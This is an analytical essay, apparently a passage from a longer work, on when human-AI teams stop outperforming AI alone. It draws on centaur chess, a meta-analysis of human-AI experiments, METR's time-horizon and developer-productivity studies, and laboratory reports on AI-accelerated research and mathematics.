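Each domain can therefore go through two transitions, and the second is the crossover. In 2023, *Cyborg periods* placed chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi in the AI period, and visual art, programming and trading in the cyborg period. It noted that global supply chains had been in a cyborg period for decades. Kulveit and Hadshar acknowledge that some domains may never enter an AI period, and that others may have a very short cyborg period or skip it.

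They are mainly interested in the order in which domains change. If AI takes over research before it can help people coordinate, for instance, the world will look very different than if coordination comes first. They think a domain's cyborg period could be pivotal even if it is brief, because human-AI teams are the most capable actors in the domain while it lasts. This gives people a reason to practise such teamwork early, in areas where automation is already advanced. Unlike Cowen's argument, theirs does not depend on the partnership lasting.

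In the comments under the essay, one reader asked why chess was listed in the AI period at all, since an answer on the question site StackExchange suggested that human-computer teams were still better than engines. The reader had struggled to find evidence either way and thought people were "misleadingly confident" that humans had become useless. The reply objected that the StackExchange answer's chart came from someone selling financial advice and gave engines lower ratings than other sources did, that the interview the answer cited dated from 2016, and that ratings from different pools are hard to compare.

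The reply was right to reject the evidence for a continuing advantage, but the reader was also right that the data did not justify such confidence. The last large test, in 2017, was too small to rule out a modest human contribution. *Chess as a prediction model of the artificial intelligence*, which argues against lasting symbiosis, also concedes that the claim for centaurs is hard to refute because of a lack of data.

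A second reader argued that the human can always defer to the engine and play its move. Gwern had answered this in the comments on Aaronson's *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*. Even someone resolved never to override Stockfish would do slightly worse than Stockfish, because people can misclick when copying its moves, and centaur players have lost games that way. Molina's list of accidents from the 2014 tournament supports this.

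Another comment defined the stages by how best to split a $1,000 budget between a human and an AI. This is a harsher test because the human must add more than the extra computing that the same money would buy. In the cyborg period it is best to spend some of the budget on each, and in the AI period it is best to spend it all on the AI.

Chess gives some idea of how much earlier that would put the end of the teams' advantage. In one-minute games, Stockfish gains about 60 rating points from each doubling of processor threads, compared with the centaurs' lead of about 40 in 2014. Extra hardware helps less in slow games, so one doubling might not have closed the gap, but a few probably would have. The reply in the chess dispute suggested replacing the human with $1 million of computing. That is too much, because a strong correspondence player's time costs far less and the test is fair only when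 both sides cost the same.

### The "centaur phase" in software

*Cyborg periods* had placed programming in the middle stage. By 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company that sells AI for writing software, was using the chess analogy to say how soon that stage might end. He made several forecasts on the subject in little more than a year.

Early in 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted that AI would produce as much as 90% of software code in six to nine months. Fortune (2026) judged that this had largely come true at Anthropic. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months. Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, also quotes him on engineers at Anthropic who no longer write code: "I just let the model write the code,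 I edit it". He made the remark about a "very brief" centaur phase later, in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. New Savanna's *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) lists the interview as "Is Claude Coding Us Into Irrelevance?", dated 12 February 2026.

These statements are about different things, and only the last is about the crossover. The share of code that AI writes is weak evidence about whether the human still helps. Centaurs played their engine's preferred move most of the time, and in the override model used earlier, a player who had a better move than the engine on only one decision in twenty still improved the team's results. An engineer who edits what the model writes has much the same job as a centaur, and the 90% figure doesn't show whether the editing makes the software better than the model would have made it alone.

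The Davos forecast comes closer, since a model that did all of an engineer's work would leave nothing to edit. The window Amodei gave runs until January 2027. His forecast is compatible with a centaur phase of a few years if models do "most" of the work rather than "all" of it, because people could still add value in the rest. He also expects companies to adopt new capabilities slowly, which, according to Fortune, is why he thinks human-level AI will displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years. People could therefore keep working alongside AI well after the crossover only because their employers have not yet reorganised, in which case a count of jobs would put the end of the centaur phase too late.

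### Testing the combination on other tasks

The evidence from chess covers one task over many years. Testing whether other human-AI partnerships behave the same way requires experiments on many tasks that measure the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so nearly all the teams were centaurs in the chess sense.

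The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' *g* so they could combine measures as different as accuracy and writing quality. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. A value of 0 means no difference. If results follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.23 means the average team scores at about the 41st percentile of the results it is compared with.

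| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where the human alone was better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

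On average, people did much better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than the better of them would have done alone. One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have assumed the combination to be "quite a bit better".

The split by relative strength is more useful than the overall average of −0.23, which mixes two opposite results. Combining +0.46 and −0.54 gives −0.23 only if about 70% of the weight falls on cases where the AI was better. If researchers had studied enough tasks at which people were still ahead, the average would have been positive.

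When the AI was better than the unaided humans, the teams beat the humans by 0.74 standard deviations and trailed the AI by 0.54. The AI was therefore about 1.3 standard deviations ahead of the humans, and the teams closed a little under three-fifths of that gap. This is a rough calculation from separately averaged figures, but it suggests that people took much of the AI's advice and still rejected enough of it to lose a large part of the benefit. Researchers had often tried to help by showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, but neither made a significant difference.

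Some of the measured loss may be a statistical artefact. When two scores each contain some luck, the higher one is more likely to have been lucky, so comparing the team with the better performer tends to make the team look worse than it is. If human and AI are equally good and each average comes from 50 independent trials, luck raises the higher average by about 0.08 standard deviations. That is a third of the overall loss but far too small to explain a loss of 0.54, and the effect shrinks towards zero when one side is clearly better. It also cannot explain the gains in cases where the human was ahead, because it lowers those results too.

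These experiments ended before most of today's models existed, and the size of the losses may not carry over. But the pattern does not obviously depend on the kind of AI, because it concerns whether the human or the AI was better at the task. If the pattern still holds, improvements in AI will have moved many of the same tasks from the group where teams gained to the group where they lost.

### Where chess departs from the pattern

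Chess looks unusually favourable to the human compared with these results. In the experiments, teams on average did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person. But freestyle chess teams were still beating engines ten years after Deep Blue defeated the world champion, and some of the best teams had members who would have lost every game to their own engine.

Laboratory conditions were very different from those of centaur chess. A laboratory participant typically sees one suggestion from an unfamiliar system and accepts or rejects it. Centaur players could query their engines and check one against another, they had years of practice, and those who did badly could stop entering. Human-computer teams in other fields may need similar tools and practice to remain useful after the machine outperforms the person.

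Chess also differed from the laboratory in how the advantage ended. In the laboratory, people paired with a better AI scored about half a standard deviation below the AI alone. In the 2017 chess tournament, entrants who played both as centaurs and as engines scored almost exactly the same in each mode. The many draws would have hidden a small loss, but there was no sign of one as large as in the laboratory. Experienced partners seem to learn when not to overrule the machine, so their advantage may fade to nothing without becoming a large disadvantage, and with no sudden failure for the team to notice.

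The average also does not hold for every task. Almost all of the variation among the results in the review reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, and the researchers could explain only part of it. They had too few studies to see how the factors interacted.

The most promising exception is work in which people create something, such as a text or an image, instead of choosing among fixed options. Teams did better on these creation tasks than on decision tasks, and the difference is statistically significant, but their gain on creation tasks could still be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation involves both inspiration and routine filling-in. People were better at the first, and AI could do the second as well or better. People and AI can then work on different parts without having to agree on one answer.

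But only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, and they date from years when AI was still poor at much of it. Creation tasks may have favoured teams simply because people were better at them than the AI. If so, these tasks fit the rule about relative strength, and the advantage would fade as the AI improved. Testing this would require repeating the experiments with an AI that writes or designs better than the participants do.

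Dividing the work in advance may be another exception. In most of the decision tasks, the human and the AI each produced a complete answer and the human chose between them, which is the arrangement that stopped working in chess. Only three experiments assigned each a separate part of the task from the start. Their average was +0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so they establish very little. Dividing the work makes sense as long as the human does some part better. But the team has to revisit the division with every new model, and the human's share is likely to shrink each time.

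The review also could not cover tasks that a human or an AI cannot do alone, because it required a score for each. A partnership that makes such a task possible has an obvious advantage, at least until the AI learns to do the missing part. People may have a longer-lasting role as the source of the preferences an AI is meant to serve. A comment under *Cyborg periods* argues that this keeps them valuable even where a well-aligned AI outperforms them at everything. Chess centaurs did not need a human for this, because the rules of chess define winning.

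## 2024 to 2026: researchers with AI and AI working alone

Testing human-AI partnerships in AI research is expensive because a single task can occupy an expert for days. Few studies have measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same work. Some studies compare unaided experts with *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors. Others compare people who have AI with people who do not. Neither kind compares the team with the AI alone, which is the comparison needed to identify the crossover.

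### Experts against agents

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, compared experts with AI agents in *RE-Bench* (2024). It set seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. Each problem came with a working but poor solution. Matching that solution scored 0, and matching a strong reference solution scored 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They scored above 0 in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%.

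The winner depended on the time allowed. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people, and one agent wrote faster graphics code than any of the experts, but the agents gained less from extra time. In 2013, some chess players similarly thought that humans no longer helped an engine at ninety minutes per game but still did at a day per move.

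For the 32-hour result, METR added up the time of separate attempts and counted the best of them, rather than having one person work for four days. Part of the experts' lead therefore came from having several people try different things. RE-Bench also did not test experts and AI agents working together. A team in which the agent tries many quick ideas and the expert develops the best one might have beaten either working alone.

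### What developers gain from AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI affected developers' speed. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature software projects they had known for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

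The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually slowed them down, and their estimates were off by about forty percentage points. This is a reason to distrust any measure of uplift that relies on researchers' own sense of how much faster they work.

The trial did not run the AI tools alone on the same tasks, so the slowdown could mean that the AI was bad at this work, or that it was fairly good and the developers lost time prompting, waiting and correcting. In the second case, the tools might have done better with less supervision.

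METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results the following February (METR 2026). The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI this time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero.

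METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the trial now paid $50 an hour instead of $150. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

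*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, found an overall speedup of 6%, but 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial benefit. The developers apparently had some idea where AI would help, so the tasks they withheld probably had larger gains than the ones they submitted. For example, if a developer saved 6% on nine ten-hour tasks but withheld one that AI would have cut from twenty hours to two, including it would raise the overall saving to 21%.

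Newer working habits also make time a worse measure. Developers who run several agents at once often do something unrelated while they wait, and find it hard to say how long any one task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore treats the trial as evidence of real acceleration but calls the method "now unreliable". METR's later pilot compared two models on a fixed research task, so participants could not choose their tasks. But the pilot had no group working without AI, and neither it nor the two trials tested AI working alone.

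### METR's November 2026 report

The most recent large comparison of AI with unaided experts is METR's report of 20 November 2026 on skills relevant to AI research. In it, Kinniment and colleagues express much of what they found as a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The usual calculation fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

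probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *H* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the probability of success is one half. A 27-hour horizon therefore means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, not that it works for 27 hours or can be trusted with tasks of that length. If *b* is 1, the model succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about seven hours or less.

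In March 2025, the longest horizon for any model was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. In 2024, the experts in RE-Bench were still slightly ahead of the agents after eight hours.

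By analogy with chess, these tasks have passed the point that Deep Blue reached in 1997, years before the crossover. But in the laboratory experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, when the AI was better than the person, teams on average did worse than the AI alone. METR's comparison has no arm in which the skilled people work with the models, so it can't show which precedent research engineering will follow.

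METR also gave models tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on such hard-to-score tasks too.

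The test-design result is relevant to the crossover because AI researchers design tests as part of their work. But METR's staff were judging usefulness to METR, and the result's significance depends largely on how often they would want to use a test proposed by a human colleague, particularly if they did not know who had written it. A proposal that is useless as written can also save time if a researcher repairs it.

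### Why the measurements are getting harder

Long tasks are expensive to calibrate. To time two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, an evaluator would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work, so evaluators often estimate the time instead. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described the problem in March, shortly after joining METR. Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's new model, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved so many of the test's tasks that few were left to show its limit. METR has since added harder tasks, but each generation of models solves most of those too.

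Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the time horizons more than it affects their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, and counting failed attempts as well raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62. ErnestScribbler could not check whether more skilled people had worked on the longer tasks, which might change the doubling time too.

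The same proportional increase in time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to thirty was therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

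### Tasks from inside the laboratories

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and everything needed to finish them, while researchers' requests are often vaguer and may depend on knowledge that only colleagues have. Benchmark designers have begun to use real requests, and *ARE-bench* (2026) tests agents in real researchers' sessions and workspaces. The laboratories have their own, larger collections of such material.

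OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks its researchers gave to coding agents. An automatic classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded and how long the task would have taken a person, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours of human work.

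The fact that a researcher intervened doesn't show that the agent needed help. The researcher may have saved the session by noticing that the agent had misunderstood the experiment, or may only have delayed it by interrupting a sound plan. The same is true when a human overrides the engine in centaur chess. OpenAI could test whether interventions help by letting agents finish a random share of sessions without interruption and comparing the results.

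The agents' total running time is even weaker evidence. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. This figure does not measure how much the agents achieved, since a day spent on a bad idea counts as much as a day spent solving a problem. Researchers also ran more experiments than before, but OpenAI's computing capacity had grown considerably too.

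OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Writing code was still a large category, and technical help and the monitoring of experiments had grown notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text. People still decided which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up a system. Agents may have been bad at planning, or researchers may not have asked them to do it, and the records can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

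In November the company published a second report called *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents now completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. An average over all these tasks would depend mostly on how many of each kind researchers submitted.

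OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time on work that takes a person an afternoon. That looks low beside METR's 27-hour horizon, which means that the best public model succeeds half the time on METR's tasks that take a person more than three working days. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the two kinds of measurement at an 80% success rate. He estimated that the horizon on METR's tasks would be 33 times as long as the horizon in internal work for the models in use at OpenAI, and 41 times as long for those in use at Google.

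Part of this gap is real, because researchers' requests are messier than benchmarks. METR has noted that project maintainers would reject many of the code changes that pass a popular automatic test. But part of the gap may come from how the laboratories count successes. If a person steps in during a session, nobody learns whether the agent would have finished alone, and if such sessions do not count as autonomous successes, the laboratories will underestimate the internal horizon. Naam's METR figures are also extrapolations from a broad index of benchmark scores, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. Even a fivefold or tenfold gap would matter, because a human can contribute much more when the agent fails half of three-hour tasks than when it fails half of 27-hour tasks.

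In the stricter test, the team has to beat an AI that also receives the money saved by removing the human. How much this extra money matters depends on how much the researcher already spends on agents. In August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agents a day at public prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. By November, according to Udinmwen, the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day. A researcher who costs $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day. Adding that $4,000 would multiply the median researcher's agent budget nearly eightfold, but it would increase a $23,000 budget by only 17%, so the stricter test is almost the same as the ordinary one for the heaviest users.

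### How much faster is research with AI?

Laboratories also try to estimate uplift for research as a whole. Many of these estimates appear in system cards, which describe a new model and its pre-release tests. In November 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a survey of 18 employees who used its coding tool heavily. They estimated that the model multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three, but none thought it could completely replace a junior researcher.

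These answers are compatible, since a tool can double what someone produces without being able to do the whole job. But both are opinions, and the developers in METR's first trial were confident that AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR (2026) thought that a similar survey, which Anthropic later used in a risk report from February, provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could influence the answers.

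In its more recent system cards, Anthropic instead estimates how much progress has accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speedup of at least 1.5 times from the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7 times from a later card for a Haiku model. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the figure to about 1.9.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided internal benchmark scores, data on computing and training, its own analyses of the speedup, and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz's summary, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own work on research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If the pace did double, AI's contribution alone would have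 raised it by a factor of at least 1.5.

The public cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations. The factor of two also compares two periods, and Anthropic's researchers were already using weaker AI in the earlier one, so it measures the combined gain from better AI and everything else that changed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on scored tasks.

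Davidson separates research labour from research progress. Agents can supply a lot of extra labour, but experiments still need computing time, so progress need not grow in proportion. A doubling of progress at Anthropic might have taken much more than a doubling of labour, so the uplift in labour can't be inferred from the rate of progress alone.

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, took another approach, using the growth of Anthropic's code output to infer how much AI had helped its researchers. Suppose they once spent half their time on code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that every project needs the two in fixed proportion. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could only double the time they spent on the other work, so they would finish at most twice as many projects and need at most twice as much code.

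A larger increase in code would then mean that one of these assumptions is wrong. AI may also be speeding up work other than coding, which would make the uplift larger than two, or researchers may be using more code per project because it now takes less effort to write. A reader of Kwa's post favoured the second explanation, writing that teams could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa acknowledges that colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no other human has.

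None of these estimates measures how well the AI would have done the research alone. A doubling of speed with Anthropic's researchers present doesn't show whether progress would have stopped, slowed or carried on if they had all left in October 2025.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Humans now do almost none of the work in some mathematical research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) adds that the model had received about 4,000 problems, most of them in a single prompt.

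In chess terms, the model was close to an engine-only entrant. People assembled the problems, wrote the prompts, and decided to publish and later to withdraw, but for most problems they gave the model no guidance while it worked. Working alone, it scored 372 out of about 4,000, or roughly 9%, counting partial progress.

A nine per cent success rate is extraordinary for research problems, though it would be poor for homework exercises. Without a comparison group of mathematicians working with the model, it doesn't show how much they could have added. They might have rescued many of the 3,600 failed attempts by suggesting a lemma or pointing out a dead end, or they might have added almost nothing. OpenAI could find out by giving mathematicians the same model and a random sample of the problems it had failed to solve, and having the model retry the same sample alone with an equal amount of computing.

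Software did some of the checking as well. According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that a proof checker can verify. The checker tests every logical step, so nobody has to read the argument to know it is valid. A person may still want to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

People had a more visible part in a result of 23 November 2026. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm that finds a network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. It runs in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Computer scientists had known a method that uses random choices since the 1990s, and had looked for one without them for decades.

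Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", by OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Scott Aaronson quoted their account in a blog post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

By their own description, the humans on this team added very little to finding a correct algorithm, but they may have added a lot to producing a paper that other people can follow and rely on. Whether they did is unclear, because they don't compare the paper with what the model would have written if they had asked it to check and simplify its own argument. To test this, independent referees could grade the model's first draft, a version revised by the model alone and the published paper without knowing which was which.

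A single success also doesn't show how often such teams succeed. For every spanning-tree paper, there may be many problems on which a similar team made no progress or spent a week following the model's wrong suggestions.

### Which comparisons are missing

| Evidence | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Becker and colleagues, and METR's second trial | Yes | No | Yes |
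| METR's pilot on a fixed research task | No | No | Yes, with two different models |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's records of agent sessions | No | Only where nobody happened to intervene | Yes |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | No | No | Yes, in two periods |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | No | Almost | No |
| Spanning-tree paper | Decades of earlier attempts | No | Yes |

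No row in the table has a controlled comparison between the team and the AI alone. Freestyle chess provided one, almost by accident, when it let engines enter. METR could add one to its tests fairly simply by asking the skilled people who now do the tasks unaided to do some of them with a model, under the same computing limit as the model alone.

Until someone does this, people can easily misread a rising autonomous score and a rising uplift as conflicting evidence, the first that AI is replacing researchers and the second that it is helping them. Both can rise together because both depend on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose an expert needs 27 hours for a task. An agent attempts it first, and the expert spends three hours checking the result. If the agent has failed, the expert always notices and does the task by hand.

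| Agent's success rate alone | Expert's average hours per task | Uplift | Team's success rate | Team's lead over the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.5 | 1.6 times | 100% | 50 points |
| 80% | 8.4 | 3.2 times | 100% | 20 points |
| 95% | 4.4 | 6.2 times | 100% | 5 points |
| 100% | 3 | 9 times | 100% | 0 |

With an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks alone, the expert works more than three times as fast, and the team also completes the fifth of tasks that the agent would have failed. Uplift is greatest in the last row, where the expert spends three hours confirming work that was already correct.

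Real experts miss some failures and reject some good work, so the team's lead would be smaller than this and might reach zero earlier. Detecting a smaller lead requires a larger trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point lead in the third row, evaluators would need about 150 tasks in each arm. For a one-point lead, they would need nearly 800, more than three times the 228 in Fithian's data.

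## Where open-ended research differs from chess

Nobody has yet tested in a trial whether researchers improve on AI working alone, so forecasters have to rely on the chess record. How well that record predicts the answer depends on how research differs from chess. Some differences should keep people useful for longer than they were in centaur chess, others should end their usefulness sooner, and one could keep people working after they have stopped improving the result.

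### Choosing the question and judging the answer

The rules of chess define what counts as winning, and nobody disputes the final score. Researchers choose their own questions, and their colleagues may argue for years about whether an answer is right or was worth having.

This difference prolongs the human role because AI learns best from clear scores. According to the MIT Technology Review article that Newsroom America summarises, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Developers find the method harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Consistent with this, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it cannot yet, based on early results from an evaluation called InnovationEval.

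Contested scores also make the crossover harder to see. Suppose a team's research plan is better than the AI's in 60 cases out of 100, and judges pick the better plan 60% of the time. They will prefer the team's plan in 52 cases: 36 of the 60 in which it was better and 16 of the 40 in which it was worse. Detecting a lead that small would take about 4,900 comparisons, compared with about 190 if the judges were always right. A laboratory could therefore leave people in charge of planning long after they had stopped helping, or remove them while they still helped, without having the data to notice.

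However, large parts of research can be scored automatically, and chess is a reasonable guide to those. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a clock can measure how fast a program runs. In METR's pilot comparing two models as assistants, participants tried to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and nobody had to judge whose work was more promising.

But somebody had decided that the script was worth speeding up, and a proof checker can't assess whether a theorem was worth proving. As AI takes over the tasks that can be scored automatically, more of people's remaining work will be choosing and judging what is worth doing. Benchmarks are a poor guide to this work because they favour tasks that software can mark. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than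 extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. If he is right, AI could pass the crossover on the chess-like parts of research well before it does on the rest.

### Few results to learn from

AlphaZero could play game after game against itself and get a result at the end of each one. A researcher testing whether a new training method works on a large model may have to wait weeks for a single expensive result.

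In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee, with each copy thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Even with 900 times as much thinking, they expected a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold back progress.

When experiments are scarce, choosing them well matters more than having many ideas. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and its staff already propose 300. A machine that adds thousands of equally good proposals seems to contribute nothing. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* likewise concludes that if a digital researcher's ideas are only as good as the best human's, the laboratory should run "zero copies" of it.

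Research ideas vary in quality, so the 50 best human proposals and the 50 best AI proposals will usually do better together than the 100 best from either list, provided someone can tell which are best. AI can also make experiments cheaper, for instance by finding a bug before the laboratory runs the code for a week.

The same argument favours the AI's proposals once the AI chooses experiments better than people do. If 12% of its proposals succeed and only 10% of the researchers' do, each human proposal that takes one of the laboratory's scarce slots from an AI proposal reduces the expected number of successes by 0.02.

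Slow feedback limits human learning as well. A researcher may see the results of a few dozen large experiments in a career, while a laboratory could train an AI on its records of every experiment it has run. Each experiment eventually produces a result, so an AI can learn to predict which experiments will work, but it would find it much harder to learn which questions matter.

According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further when it assessed Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This doesn't contradict Forethought's interviews, in which researchers considered 900 times as much labour. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, and a shortage of computing that is tolerable at that pace could become severe long before labour increased 900-fold.

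### Research has no draws

Most top-level chess games end in draws, which left human-engine teams little room to show an advantage. Research has no equivalent of a draw. If a researcher's suggestion makes a training method 1% more efficient, the laboratory gets the full 1%, however good the method already was.

Small contributions can also build on one another. A laboratory that makes 100 successive improvements, each 1% larger because a person was involved, ends up about 2.7 times as far ahead as it would have without that person. Every chess game starts from the same position, so a centaur's good move in one game doesn't help it in the next.

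I think this is the most important reason to expect that people could remain useful in research for longer than in chess. But harm compounds in the same way. If human involvement makes each step 1% worse, then after 100 steps the laboratory has only 37% of what it would otherwise have had. A strong engine can often still draw after a slightly inferior move, whereas a research programme may carry a bad decision forward for years.

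Some research has a ceiling. Every algorithm for the minimum spanning tree must read the whole network, so nobody can improve on the new linear-time method by more than a constant factor. Nobody can make a correct proof more correct, either. People can still contribute by finding another question, which is the part of research with no automatic score.

With no ceiling, the AI can also keep improving. Suppose an AI produces 100 units of output alone and a person adds 5. If a later AI produces 1,000 and the person still adds 5, the person's contribution falls from 5% of the AI's output to 0.5%. If the random variation in results had grown along with the output, detecting that contribution would take a much larger trial.

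### Dividing the work

A centaur team has to agree on one move, so much of the human's job is to accept or replace the engine's choice. Researchers can split a project between people and AI, so a person may be worth including even if the AI is faster at every part.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 10 analyses or 20 reviews, and a human can do 1 analysis or 10 reviews. An hour of reviewing costs the AI 10 analyses but costs the human only one. Economists say that the human has a *comparative advantage* in reviewing. If every analysis needs one review, and each side has three hours, the results are:

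| Arrangement | AI's three hours | Human's three hours | Reviewed analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 analyses, 20 reviews | – | 20 |
| Human does analyses | 19 analyses, 22 reviews | 3 analyses | 22 |
| Human does reviews | 30 analyses | 30 reviews | 30 |

The human raises output by half despite being slower at both jobs. Even if the human wrongly rejected one sound analysis in ten, the team would still finish 27. Approving faulty analyses could do more damage.

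In this example, the crossover never happens as long as the team and the lone AI have the same amount of computing, because the human always frees some AI time for analysis. However, the value of that time changes. Ten human reviews take an hour and save the AI half an hour. A researcher who costs $1 million a year costs about $500 an hour, so the laboratory would do better to spend that money on more AI unless an hour of AI costs more than $1,000.

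In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar result for a whole economy in which computing can do all valuable work. As computing expands, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to replace the worker.

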